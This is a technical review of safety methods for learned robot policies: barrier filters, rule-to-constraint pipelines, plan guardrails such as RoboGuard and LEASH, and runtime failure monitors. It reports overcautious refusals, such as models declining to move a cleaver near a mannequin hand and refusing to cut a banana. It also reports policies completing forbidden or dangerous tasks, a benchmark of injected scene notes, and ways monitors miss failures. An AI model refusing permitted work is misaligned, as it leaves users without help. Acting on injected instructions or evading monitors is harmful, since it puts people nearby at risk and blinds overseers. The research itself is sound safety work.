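The barrier theorem applies only if the controller satisfies the barrier condition in every state. A filter checks the condition before each command, whereas a reward only penalizes violations in states that occur during training. Without the filter, nothing prevents the network from outputting an unsafe command in an unfamiliar state. Successful tests are evidence about similar situations, and even there they leave some uncertainty. After a thousand runs without a collision, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still about one in 330 runs.

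HULK, which applies CBF-RL to a humanoid carrying heavy loads, shows how a learned barrier can improve behaviour without enforcing a limit. The barrier concerns the point where the robot would have to step to avoid falling. In simulated push tests, this point went an average of 25 cm beyond the area supported by the feet for the policy trained without the barrier, and 16 cm for the one trained with it. The strongest push the robot survived from every direction rose from 110 to 130 newtons. Dang and colleagues state that the barrier provides no safety guarantee at runtime because the final policy runs without a filter.

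A policy also can't learn to respect a barrier that depends on information its sensors don't provide. *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls. In one simulated test with a fixed head camera, a policy trained without a barrier dodged 86 percent of throws. Adding a simple barrier reward for each body part raised this to 89 percent. A stricter barrier for the whole body lowered it to 76 percent, probably because the camera didn't locate the ball accurately enough. Keeping the stricter barrier as a runtime filter raised success to 90 percent, but the filter received the ball's exact position from the simulator. The real robot used the simpler barrier reward without a filter and dodged 19 of 20 throws, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 25 percent.

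Adding a filter can still help after safety-focused training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a policy trained with a safe reinforcement learning method had 10.04 constraint violations per second on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. A runtime filter reduced this to 0.80 without retraining.

### Keeping the filter on

If the filter stays on, the policy can train on the task reward alone. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that, under certain conditions, this costs nothing in performance. For every state $s$ in the safe set,

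$$\sup_{\pi} V_F^{\pi}(s) = \sup_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s).$$

The left side is the highest expected return of any policy acting through the filter $F$. The right side is the highest expected return of any policy that never breaks the rule. The main conditions are:

- The filter is perfect, meaning it never lets the robot leave the largest possible safe set and never changes an action that would keep the robot inside it.
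- Every run starts in that set.
- The dynamics, the reward function and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The same filter runs during training and deployment.

The proof starts from the fact that any policy acting through a perfect filter is safe, so it can't earn more reward than the best safe policy. The filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy earns as much with the filter as without it. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a neural network will find the best policy. A barrier filter that brakes earlier than necessary also fails the first condition, so the best policy under it may be slower than the best safe policy.

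In simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues used a filter that predicted whether the car could still stop safely after each action. The car never violated the safety constraints in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its returns matched or exceeded those of ordinary reinforcement learning and constrained policy optimization (CPO).

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to robots for which no filter is available in advance. They train the filter and the task policy together:

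1. The task policy proposes an action $a$, the filter network changes it to $a'$, and the simulated robot carries out $a'$.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the task policy from the task reward, with the filter held fixed.
3. A safety critic and a backup actor learn from stored experience, in the same roles as the critic and actor in Li's humanoid filter. Here $Q(s,a')$ estimates the worst future harm after action $a'$, so positive values mean a violation.
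4. The filter network trains to minimise

$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{Q(s,a') + \delta,\ 0\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ increases during training, so that safety comes to outweigh small corrections.

The backup actor also controls the robot in some training runs, which gives the critic data about the backup actor's actions. After training, only the task policy and the filter network run on the robot. If no action is safe, the filter's objective favours the least harmful one, whereas an ordinary barrier filter would have no solution.

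On Car-Circle, a Safety Gym task that rewards a car for driving quickly around a circle within boundaries, FAITH had no violations and an average return of 19.2. All the baselines had violations, including those using penalties, Lagrange multipliers or a simpler barrier filter. When Zhang and colleagues did not train the task policy through the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6 percent of runs were unsafe. Training a new task policy through the finished filter gave a return of 18.5 without violations, so the filter did not depend on one particular policy.

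The next tests of FAITH used a simulated G1 with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. In one task the robot walked, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The baselines used an ordinary walking policy, either alone or with a barrier filter on its velocity command. Each percentage comes from 4,096 runs.

| Method | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
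|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Velocity filter, $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Velocity filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH earned about the same return as the velocity filter with $\alpha = 1$ but had 2 unsafe runs instead of 12. In the push task, its small safety advantage over the filter with $\alpha = 0$ could be chance, and its return was much lower. Falling did not count as a violation, and FAITH often avoided the protected region by letting the robot fall away from it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training with the filter, because FAITH's filter also controlled the whole body, while the baseline filter changed only the velocity.

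FAITH's filter is a neural network that only approximates a perfect filter, so Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the deployed controller's safety. Their tests on a real G1 were demonstrations without safety statistics.

### Adapting an existing policy to a fixed filter

Retraining from scratch may be impractical if a robot already has a capable policy. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes policies that make a humanoid copy a reference motion. Its method, CoFiT, uses a whole-body barrier filter from *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

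The original policies conflict with this filter. A correction that keeps the torso clear of an obstacle can disturb the robot's balance, and the policies have not learned to recover balance under a filter. If the reference motion passes through an obstacle, the policies keep reaching forward while the filter holds the arm back. They receive no information about the obstacle, so nothing in their input indicates whether the hand should move left or right to avoid it.

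CoFiT addresses these conflicts through further reinforcement learning:

1. It adds inputs that describe the nearest constraint: the current margin, how fast it is changing, and which changes to the action would increase it. The policy also receives a short history of this information and of the filter's corrections. The new connections start with weights of zero, so the policy initially behaves as before.
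2. The policy proposes joint targets, and the filter corrects the resulting motor torques before the simulated robot moves.
3. The reward combines the original tracking reward with penalties for large corrections, for proposals that violate the barrier condition, and for cases where the filter has to relax a constraint because it can't satisfy all of them.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and the filter stays on at deployment.

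Mohnot and colleagues tested two existing tracking systems, TWIST2 and SONIC, in simulated scenes where obstacles overlapped the reference motion. The filter was on in every test. Each cell gives the share of time in violation and, in brackets, the average tracking error.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% (4.1 cm) | 20.5% (7.1 cm) |
| With the filter | 19.3% (3.8 cm) | 14.2% (12.6 cm) |
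| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% (5.5 cm) | 13.4% (13.6 cm) |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% (3.5 cm) | 12.4% (12.5 cm) |
| CoFiT, with all of these | 1.7% (4.3 cm) | 11.3% (13.1 cm) |

Switching on the filter during training helped TWIST2 only a little. Giving the policy information about the constraint helped far more, because the policy could then respond to an obstacle before the filter had to intervene. Since this information doesn't depend on the obstacle's shape, engineers can in principle add new obstacles without retraining, whereas CBF-RL builds its barriers into the policy. SONIC improved less than TWIST2, and it tracked the reference much less accurately after any training with the filter.

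When a real G1 robot reached past a basketball, TWIST2 spent 8 percent of the time in violation after training with CoFiT, compared with 47 percent after further training without the filter. Operators had to stop the untuned policy with the filter in 5 of 10 trials because the robot thrashed, but they never had to stop CoFiT. For SONIC, time in violation fell from 7.6 to 5.2 percent, but tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. The whole-body filter ran 50 times a second throughout, which was fast enough for these trials.

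Some violations remain with the filter on, so keeping it on does not guarantee safety either. This filter can relax its constraints, and its model of the robot is imperfect. Still, the filter used by Mohnot and colleagues checks every command, a safeguard that a policy running alone lacks. For a strict avoidance constraint, the best choice is to train with the filter and a correction penalty, give the policy information about the constraint, and leave the filter on. Any avoidance the policy has learned then provides some protection if the filter fails.

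### Policies trained by imitation

CBF-RL, FAITH and CoFiT all use reinforcement learning, so their results don't directly apply to a VLA trained on demonstrations. Imitation learning can use the filtered actions as training targets instead of a correction penalty. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between steps that improve task performance and steps that move the policy's actions towards their filtered versions. If the policy outputs 1.0 m/s in a recorded situation where the limit is 0.5 m/s, the safety steps train it towards 0.5 m/s. Because the dataset is fixed, these corrections cover only the recorded situations, and a robot that drifts from them still needs the filter.

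## How does a rule stated in language become an enforceable constraint?

A safety filter needs an equation for the forbidden region, but people state rules in words, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop". Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and each can add an error that no later step corrects. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built the whole chain for a robot arm. When the arm holds a cup of water near a laptop, it works as follows:

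1. Software merges 50 to 200 depth-camera images into a cloud of 3D points for each object and gives each cloud a label. If it labels the laptop as a tray, nothing after this step will protect the laptop.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, decides which spatial relations are unsafe. Given "cup of water" and "laptop", it should return "above". It can miss a hazard or invent one.
3. Software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. "Above the laptop" is now a column of space. If the camera misjudges the laptop's position by 3 cm, the column is off by 3 cm too.
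4. The surface defines a barrier function $h$, which is zero on the surface and positive outside it. The function takes only the gripper's position as input, so the engineer has to widen the column to allow for the size of the cup.
5. A barrier filter adjusts the joint velocities 45 times a second so that $h$ never becomes negative. This works as long as the arm follows its commands.

If each step is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only 77 percent of the time.

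In this system the language model infers the rules from common sense, and a rule stated by an operator would enter at the second step. Brunke and colleagues tested that step against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked GPT-4o for all the constraints at once, it found 78 percent of them, but only 29 percent of those it wrote were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99 percent, and 60 percent of those it wrote were correct. The other 40 percent were unnecessary, and such constraints can force the robot into pointless detours. They also adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so the model may do worse with new objects.

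People then steered the arm by remote control. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint in 59 percent of time steps without a filter, 42 percent with a filter that only prevented collisions, and none with the full system. But these figures only count violations of constraints that the system itself had written, so they leave out any constraint it failed to write. The objects also stayed still unless the robot moved them. The rule to keep the cup upright is weaker than the others because the filter penalises tilting instead of forbidding it.

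### Adding a filter to an existing VLA

*VLSA* presents AEGIS, a system that adds a barrier filter to a VLA trained by imitation, without retraining it. AEGIS deals only with collisions, so its rule is "don't hit the obstacle". The difficulty is working out which object is the obstacle, because a robot that treats every object as an obstacle can't pick anything up.

1. At the start of the episode, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
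2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the box into a cloud of points. Software removes the background and stray points, then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.
4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The distance between the two serves as the filter's barrier function.

Each correction takes about 0.4 milliseconds, which is negligible at 20 commands a second.

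*VLSA* proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the first three steps are correct and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The third step can easily leave part of an object outside its ellipsoid, because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre. On a long object, some of those points may be real parts of the object.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the robot's path, which gives 32 scenarios and 1,600 episodes. The table compares the VLA π0.5 with and without AEGIS when the robot could both move and rotate its gripper. An episode with a collision can still count as a task success.

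| Task group | No collision, π0.5 | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success usually rose with the filter because, without it, the robot often knocked the obstacle over and then couldn't reach its target. Success fell on the long tasks. *VLSA* reports that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy doesn't recover from them.

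Almost a third of episodes had a collision despite the proof. *VLSA* attributes most of these to choosing the wrong obstacle, getting its location wrong or making the ellipsoid too small. These are errors in the inputs to the last step, whose mathematics held up. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things.

AEGIS also goes wrong when the obstacle moves, because it locates the obstacle only once. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a version of SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared a filter built once from the simulator's exact positions with their own filter, KNOWS, which updates every obstacle's position at each step. The table gives collision rates, averaged over the four task groups.

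| Filter | Still obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Built once at the start | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS, updated every step | 27% | 27% |

Calling a large vision-language model at every step would take too long. KNOWS instead identifies the object the robot is reaching for from the VLA's attention values, which show what part of the image the policy is using most. It treats everything else as an obstacle. The whole process takes 49 milliseconds, within the 50 available.

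This makes KNOWS unsuitable for a rule about which object to touch. If an operator says "not the knife" and the policy ignores the "not", as VLAs often do, the attention values point to the knife. The filter then removes the knife from its list of obstacles and lets the robot take it.

### A smooth motion can still be the wrong act

*Physical safety* concerns collisions, forces and speeds, while *semantic safety* concerns what an action means in its context. Handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife can require the same motion, so a collision filter would allow both.

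*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios built around this difference. Both scenarios in a pair need the same skill and have the same layout, but one is harmless and the other dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The benchmark has 51 risky tasks in seven categories, from fire to loss of property. The pairing helps distinguish caution from the lack of skill that made some policies in ManiGuard look safe.

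Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs to imitate only harmless demonstrations. As the policies got better at harmless tasks, they also got better at dangerous ones. On a real arm, π0 completed 46.0 percent of harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of dangerous ones. When the task was handing an object to a baby (a soft mannequin), it completed 89 percent of the harmless handovers and 82 percent of the dangerous ones.

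Even these figures understate the danger, because a robot can carry out most of a harmful act and fail only at the end. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a rollout reached a point just before the harm became irreversible. In simulation, π0 completed 33 percent of dangerous tasks but reached this point in 61 percent.

Adding demonstrations in which the robot backs away from a dangerous task reduced the real arm's completion rate on dangerous tasks to 0.4 percent, while its success rate on harmless ones stayed at 47.4 percent. Software generated these demonstrations from the same kinds of scenario that the benchmark tests, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that look and sound alike, including the baby task.

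### Translating the rule into logic

Some rules concern the robot's plan instead of the path of its gripper. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that checks plans a language model has written as a list of function calls, such as "go to aisle 3". The designer supplies general rules in plain language and a description of what the robot can do, and RoboGuard then checks the plan in two stages.

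First, a separate language model receives the rules and a map of the current scene, which lists regions, the objects in them and the routes between them. It applies each rule to the map and writes the result in LTL. If the rule is "stay off wet floors" and the map places a puddle in aisle 3, the formula is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{goto}(\textit{aisle 3}).$$

If the puddle were in aisle 2, the same rule would give a different formula, so nobody has to rewrite the rules for each new scene. This second model never receives the user's request, which keeps the request from influencing how it interprets the rules.

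Second, ordinary software turns the combined formula into an automaton and runs the plan through it step by step, much as the LTL planners do. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software discards the plan and returns the safety formula as the robot's new specification. For the delivery robot, a plan through aisle 3 would fail, and the robot would have to keep out of that aisle even if that meant not delivering the box.

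Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the formula, whatever the first planner proposed. They point out that safety still depends on whether the formula matches what the designer meant. Like a shield, the check misses a puddle that isn't on the map. It also misses one that the language model overlooks. The check covers only the function calls, so the walking policy can still cut through aisle 3 on its way to the shelf.

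The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places RoboGuard in a slow reasoning loop and AEGIS in a fast loop that corrects each command. The two complement each other because AEGIS can correct motions that RoboGuard never checks but cannot express a rule about wet floors, which RoboGuard can apply.

### Gates before the task, the action and the release

A third option is to skip the formula and ask a model directly whether each step is safe. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, did this for robot arms controlled by general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which propose one action or skill at a time without any fine-tuning for the robot. LEASH adds 13 written safety rules to the planner's prompt and places three gates between the planner and the arm:

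- The task gate checks the instruction and the current camera images before planning starts, and can end the task.
- The action gate checks each proposed action. If it rejects one, the planner has to propose another.
- The commit gate pauses a skill just before the gripper opens or pours, because the situation may have changed since the skill began.

At each gate, a fast model called Jev is given the same 13 rules and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A step passes each of the first two gates if the score is above 0.5, and passes the commit gate if the score is above 0.3. The commit gate is therefore the most lenient, although it checks the steps that are hardest to undo.

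Zhu and colleagues also built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm.

| Category | Simulated | Real | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | 29 | 3 | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water |
| Plan repair | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies between the cup and its coaster |
| Execution-time hazard | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell |
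| Injection | 12 | 2 | A note in the scene gives the robot a harmful instruction |
| Sequential memory | 15 | 2 | The user asks for a pan that was on the heat earlier |

Human reviewers labelled each run. They counted likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a cup over a laptop counts even if nothing spills. The next table gives the harm rates, and each simulated figure comes from 276 runs. Zhu and colleagues left some models out of one setting because of cost, slow responses or dangerous movements in early trials.

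| Model | Simulation, no gates | Simulation, LEASH | Real arm, no gates | Real arm, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

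Safe completions rose for every model with LEASH, so it didn't reduce harm by stopping the robots from working. Zero harmful runs out of 13 is still compatible with a harm rate of up to 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Without LEASH, the models did worst on plan repair, the category that includes the cup and the laptop. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 32 percent of these simulated runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 52 percent. With LEASH, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent.

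It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the models tested without LEASH had neither the gates nor the safety rules in their prompts. In simulation the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the written rules. One of the 13 rules, "Do not transport open liquid containers over moisture-sensitive objects", describes several of the test tasks almost exactly, so a hazard that none of the rules mentions would be a harder test.

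The gates also depend on a good planner. More than 99.9 percent of the steps they approved for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were safe, but these models rarely proposed unsafe steps. When GPT-6 Luna was the planner, the action gate approved 25 to 33 unsafe actions, depending on which model scored them.

On the real arm, the four best models all completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely with LEASH, and all failed the same two. Those tasks required moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand, standing in for a person's, and putting a knife down near it. The models mostly declined to move. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious around people. Stopping whenever someone is nearby avoids harm, but it makes a robot much less useful in a home.

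### Can a written rule book improve the judgement?

Every check that relies on a language model needs rules for the model to apply. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated such rules automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They took photographs from robots at work and used an image model to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on the table. A vision-language model then wrote instructions for the scene and a rule to prevent the harm. Another program merged the rules into a "constitution", a list that goes into the model's prompt. A language model then looked for a situation where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover it.

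In one test of robot constitutions, which are written sets of rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether an instruction violated the constitution, and its answers were compared with human judgements. With no constitution, the model judged whether the instruction was undesirable and agreed with people 83.6 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 85.1 percent with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and to 87.7 percent with the best long generated constitution. One generated list of 32 rules lowered agreement to 79.1 percent, so adding rules doesn't always help.

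The paper's headline figure of 84.3 percent is an average of this test and a second one in which the model was prompted to reverse its sense of good and bad. Detailed rules helped far more in the second test. The constitution that scored 84.3 percent has about 298,000 characters, too many for a person to review properly or a robot to process quickly. Another generated constitution, inspired by science fiction, scored 82.3 percent with only 12,545 characters.

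Rules need interpretation because applying them literally can cause failures. In a live demonstration, for example, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. None of the tests involved a moving robot. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" to check commands before they reached the motors, but didn't build it.

A model can also understand a written rule and still fail to apply it to what the camera shows. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a successor to the same benchmark. From a written description, three leading models of the time correctly named the likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. In another test, the models received a physical limit, such as a maximum weight the robot can lift, and had to point to suitable objects in an image. They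 pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Newer models have probably improved at this step, but the cup and laptop rule depends on it.

### Language model or formal constraint?

A language model can recognise hazards that nobody listed in advance. A formal constraint covers only the hazards it describes, and an engineer is unlikely to write a barrier function to keep a robot from putting a wedding ring in the dustbin. Some kind of learned judgement is therefore hard to avoid for semantic safety in an ordinary home.

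Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could stop a VLA before it did something dangerous. Averaged over the seven categories, it caught 77 percent of dangerous scenarios and wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless ones. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, this judge would stop about 8 of them, along with 99 harmless requests. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false, so users would soon want to switch it off.

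The errors were also systematic. The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote, as Brunke and colleagues do, removes random errors but not errors it makes consistently.

A formal constraint is narrower in scope but more consistent. Once the column above the laptop exists, the filter checks every command against it, whichever policy produced the command. An engineer can also test the camera error, the column's width and the braking distance separately. A LEASH gate call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, so it can only approve an action in advance. If someone slides the laptop into the cup's path after the approval, no gate checks the motion again until the robot is about to release or pour the cup.

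For the few rules that must never be broken, the formal constraint is the better choice. A language model can help write it, and a person should review the result before the robot starts work. The figures from Brunke and colleagues suggest that this review is practical, because a list with 99 percent of the necessary constraints and many unnecessary ones mainly needs deletions. Deleting constraints is easier for a reviewer than thinking of missing hazards.

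The language model can then assess everything the constraints don't cover, and it can stop an action but not lift a constraint. If it wrongly stops the robot from bringing a banana, the user only misses a snack, but a mistake could let the robot carry water over the laptop if the model were able to lift constraints.

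## What can a runtime monitor detect, and what should happen next?

The checks described so far approve or change an action before the robot carries it out. A runtime monitor only watches the run and raises an alarm, so engineers can add one without changing how the robot chooses its actions. A *specification monitor* checks a written rule and flags the step at which the robot breaks it. A *failure detector* predicts whether the robot will complete its task. Research on monitoring VLAs has concentrated on failure detectors, but these may raise no alarm when a robot breaks a rule while succeeding at its task. Nearly all the experiments below use VLAs trained by imitation.

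### Turning a rule into an alarm

In ManiGuard, the benchmark of household tasks, Peng and colleagues compile each LTLf rule into a finite automaton before the run starts. The rule for the jar tasks includes the condition $\textit{on table}\ \mathsf{W}\ \textit{closed}$, or "do not lift the jar until it is closed". The automaton for this condition needs three states, and at every step it updates its state based on whether the jar is on the table and whether it is closed.

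| Current state | Jar is closed | Jar is open, on the table | Jar is open, off the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: not closed yet | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_1$: closed at least once | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$: rule broken | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

Suppose the robot reaches for the open jar at step 1, lifts it at step 2 and closes it in the air at step 3. The automaton is in $q_0$ at step 1 and moves to $q_2$ at step 2, which triggers the alarm. It stays in $q_2$ when the robot closes the jar at step 3, because no transition leads out of that state. If the robot instead closes the jar at step 2 and lifts it at step 3, the automaton moves to $q_1$ and no alarm follows.

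The table also shows that a robot can close the jar, reopen it and then lift it without triggering an alarm, because the monitor stays in $q_1$. If the jar must be closed whenever it is off the table, the engineer should write $\mathsf{G}(\textit{on table} \vee \textit{closed})$ instead, where $\vee$ means "or".

Peng and colleagues read "closed" and "on table" directly from the simulator's physics. A real robot has to estimate them from sensors, and one false reading of "closed" moves the automaton to $q_1$, which switches the rule off for the rest of the run. If each camera frame independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing this error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 frames is 63 percent. At 20 frames a second, 1,000 frames take 50 seconds. Requiring ten identical readings in a row removes most such errors but delays the monitor by half a second.

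The alarm also comes only after the robot has broken the rule. For rules about a measurable quantity, an engineer can set a second, stricter limit as a warning. ManiGuard counts a jar as tipped when it tilts by more than 30 degrees, so a warning at 20 degrees would leave some time to react. The amount of time depends on the policy. SmolVLA, the weakest of the fine-tuned policies, typically broke the rules almost as soon as it touched an object. In the tasks with stacked objects, π0.5 typically broke them a quarter of the way through the time remaining after first contact.

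### Predicting that a run will fail

Failure detectors don't need a written rule. Some measure the policy's uncertainty, for example by sampling several actions and checking how much they differ. Others estimate progress, as in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), or look for signs of failure in the network's internal activations.

*SAFE* (2025) takes the last of these approaches. It trains a small network on the activations from successful and failed runs, labelled only by their final outcome, to output a failure score at every step. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78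 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

A high AUROC can be misleading, because failed runs in many benchmarks continue until time runs out, while successful runs end early. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that successful runs on one LIBERO benchmark took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28. Counting the steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.00. The count is useless as a warning, because it separates the runs only after the successful ones have finished. One version of SAFE adds a positive number to its score at every step, so longer runs could score higher just because they are longer.

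Detectors can also learn to recognize what a robot looks like after a failure rather than before it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 for one type of monitor on two tasks with a physical robot. In simulation, the same type reached 0.86 to 1.00 with equally few training runs. The paper attributes the gap to the share of frames in failed runs that came after the failure had begun, which was about 65 percent in simulation but only 9 to 14 percent on the physical robot, where an operator intervened quickly. The comparison also involves two different policies, which may explain part of the gap.

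In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) marked when each failure began, trained their detector only on data from before that moment, and counted an alarm as a success only if it came by then. On unseen tasks, the detector improved on the strongest learned alternative by up to 30 percent on their measure of early detection.

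### Setting the threshold

Someone has to decide how high the score must be before the alarm goes off. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from examples. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The engineer collects successful runs that played no part in training the detector, say 99 of them.
2. For each run, the software records the highest score the detector gave at any step.
3. It sorts these 99 values and uses the 90th lowest as the threshold.

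If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent, regardless of the detector's accuracy. SAFE uses a version with a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall even in successful runs.

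With a 10 percent limit, a robot making 200 deliveries a day that would otherwise succeed would still stop needlessly about 20 times. The 10 percent figure is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 99 runs the true false-alarm rate for a particular threshold could easily be anywhere from 5 to 17 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would raise the threshold to the highest of the 99 scores, so the detector would miss more failures.

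This procedure does not limit the number of missed failures or ensure that most alarms are correct. If failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they would for the vision-language judge of dangerous requests.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a different procedure that sets both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. On familiar tasks, it met both targets in every experimental run that produced a certified threshold. The detectors they compared it with met both in 57 to 71 percent of runs.

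### When the robot's surroundings change

The calibration argument fails if new runs no longer resemble the old ones. A delivery robot that moves to a warehouse with different lighting may produce higher scores on good runs, causing more false alarms. If its scores fall, the monitor will miss more failures. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target of Podolinsky and colleagues held in only 40 to 86 percent of certified runs, though this was still much better than the other detectors' 0 to 21 percent.

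In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for such changes by adding distracting objects, changing backgrounds and rewording instructions. They ran the policy again under these conditions and used the new runs to train and calibrate the detector. They measured the results with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. On a real arm, the score rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.54 with SAFECAST for π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST, a related policy.

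These gains look less impressive beside a detector that always predicts failure, which would have scored 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST because more than half of the runs failed. Both detectors scored lower than that for π0. Their scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold may do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that performance may still drop under changes that the extra runs don't cover.

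### Catching a forbidden task done well

Srivastava and Aqlan tested whether monitors notice when OpenVLA carries out a task that the instruction prohibits, as it did in 79 percent of rollouts. They compared several signals, each with a conformal threshold set for 10 percent false alarms:

- *Action entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next actions, so it is high when the policy is uncertain.
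- A *success probe* predicts from the network's activations whether the robot will complete the task. Under a prohibition, the researchers used predicted success as the alarm.
- A *goal probe* predicts from the activations which of the ten tasks the robot is carrying out.

The goal probe's alarm compares the most likely forbidden goal with the most likely permitted one:

$$s = \max_{k\ \text{forbidden}} \log p(k) \;-\; \max_{k\ \text{permitted}} \log p(k).$$

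If the probe gives "bowl on the stove" a probability of 0.8 and no permitted goal more than 0.1, the score is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. The score has to stay above the threshold for ten steps before the alarm goes off.

| Monitor | Forbidden tasks flagged | Within-pair AUROC after a change of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 21% | 0.59 |
| Success probe | 7% | 0.74 |
| Exact object positions from the simulator | 89% | 0.79 |
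| Goal probe, final layer | 100% | 0.88 |

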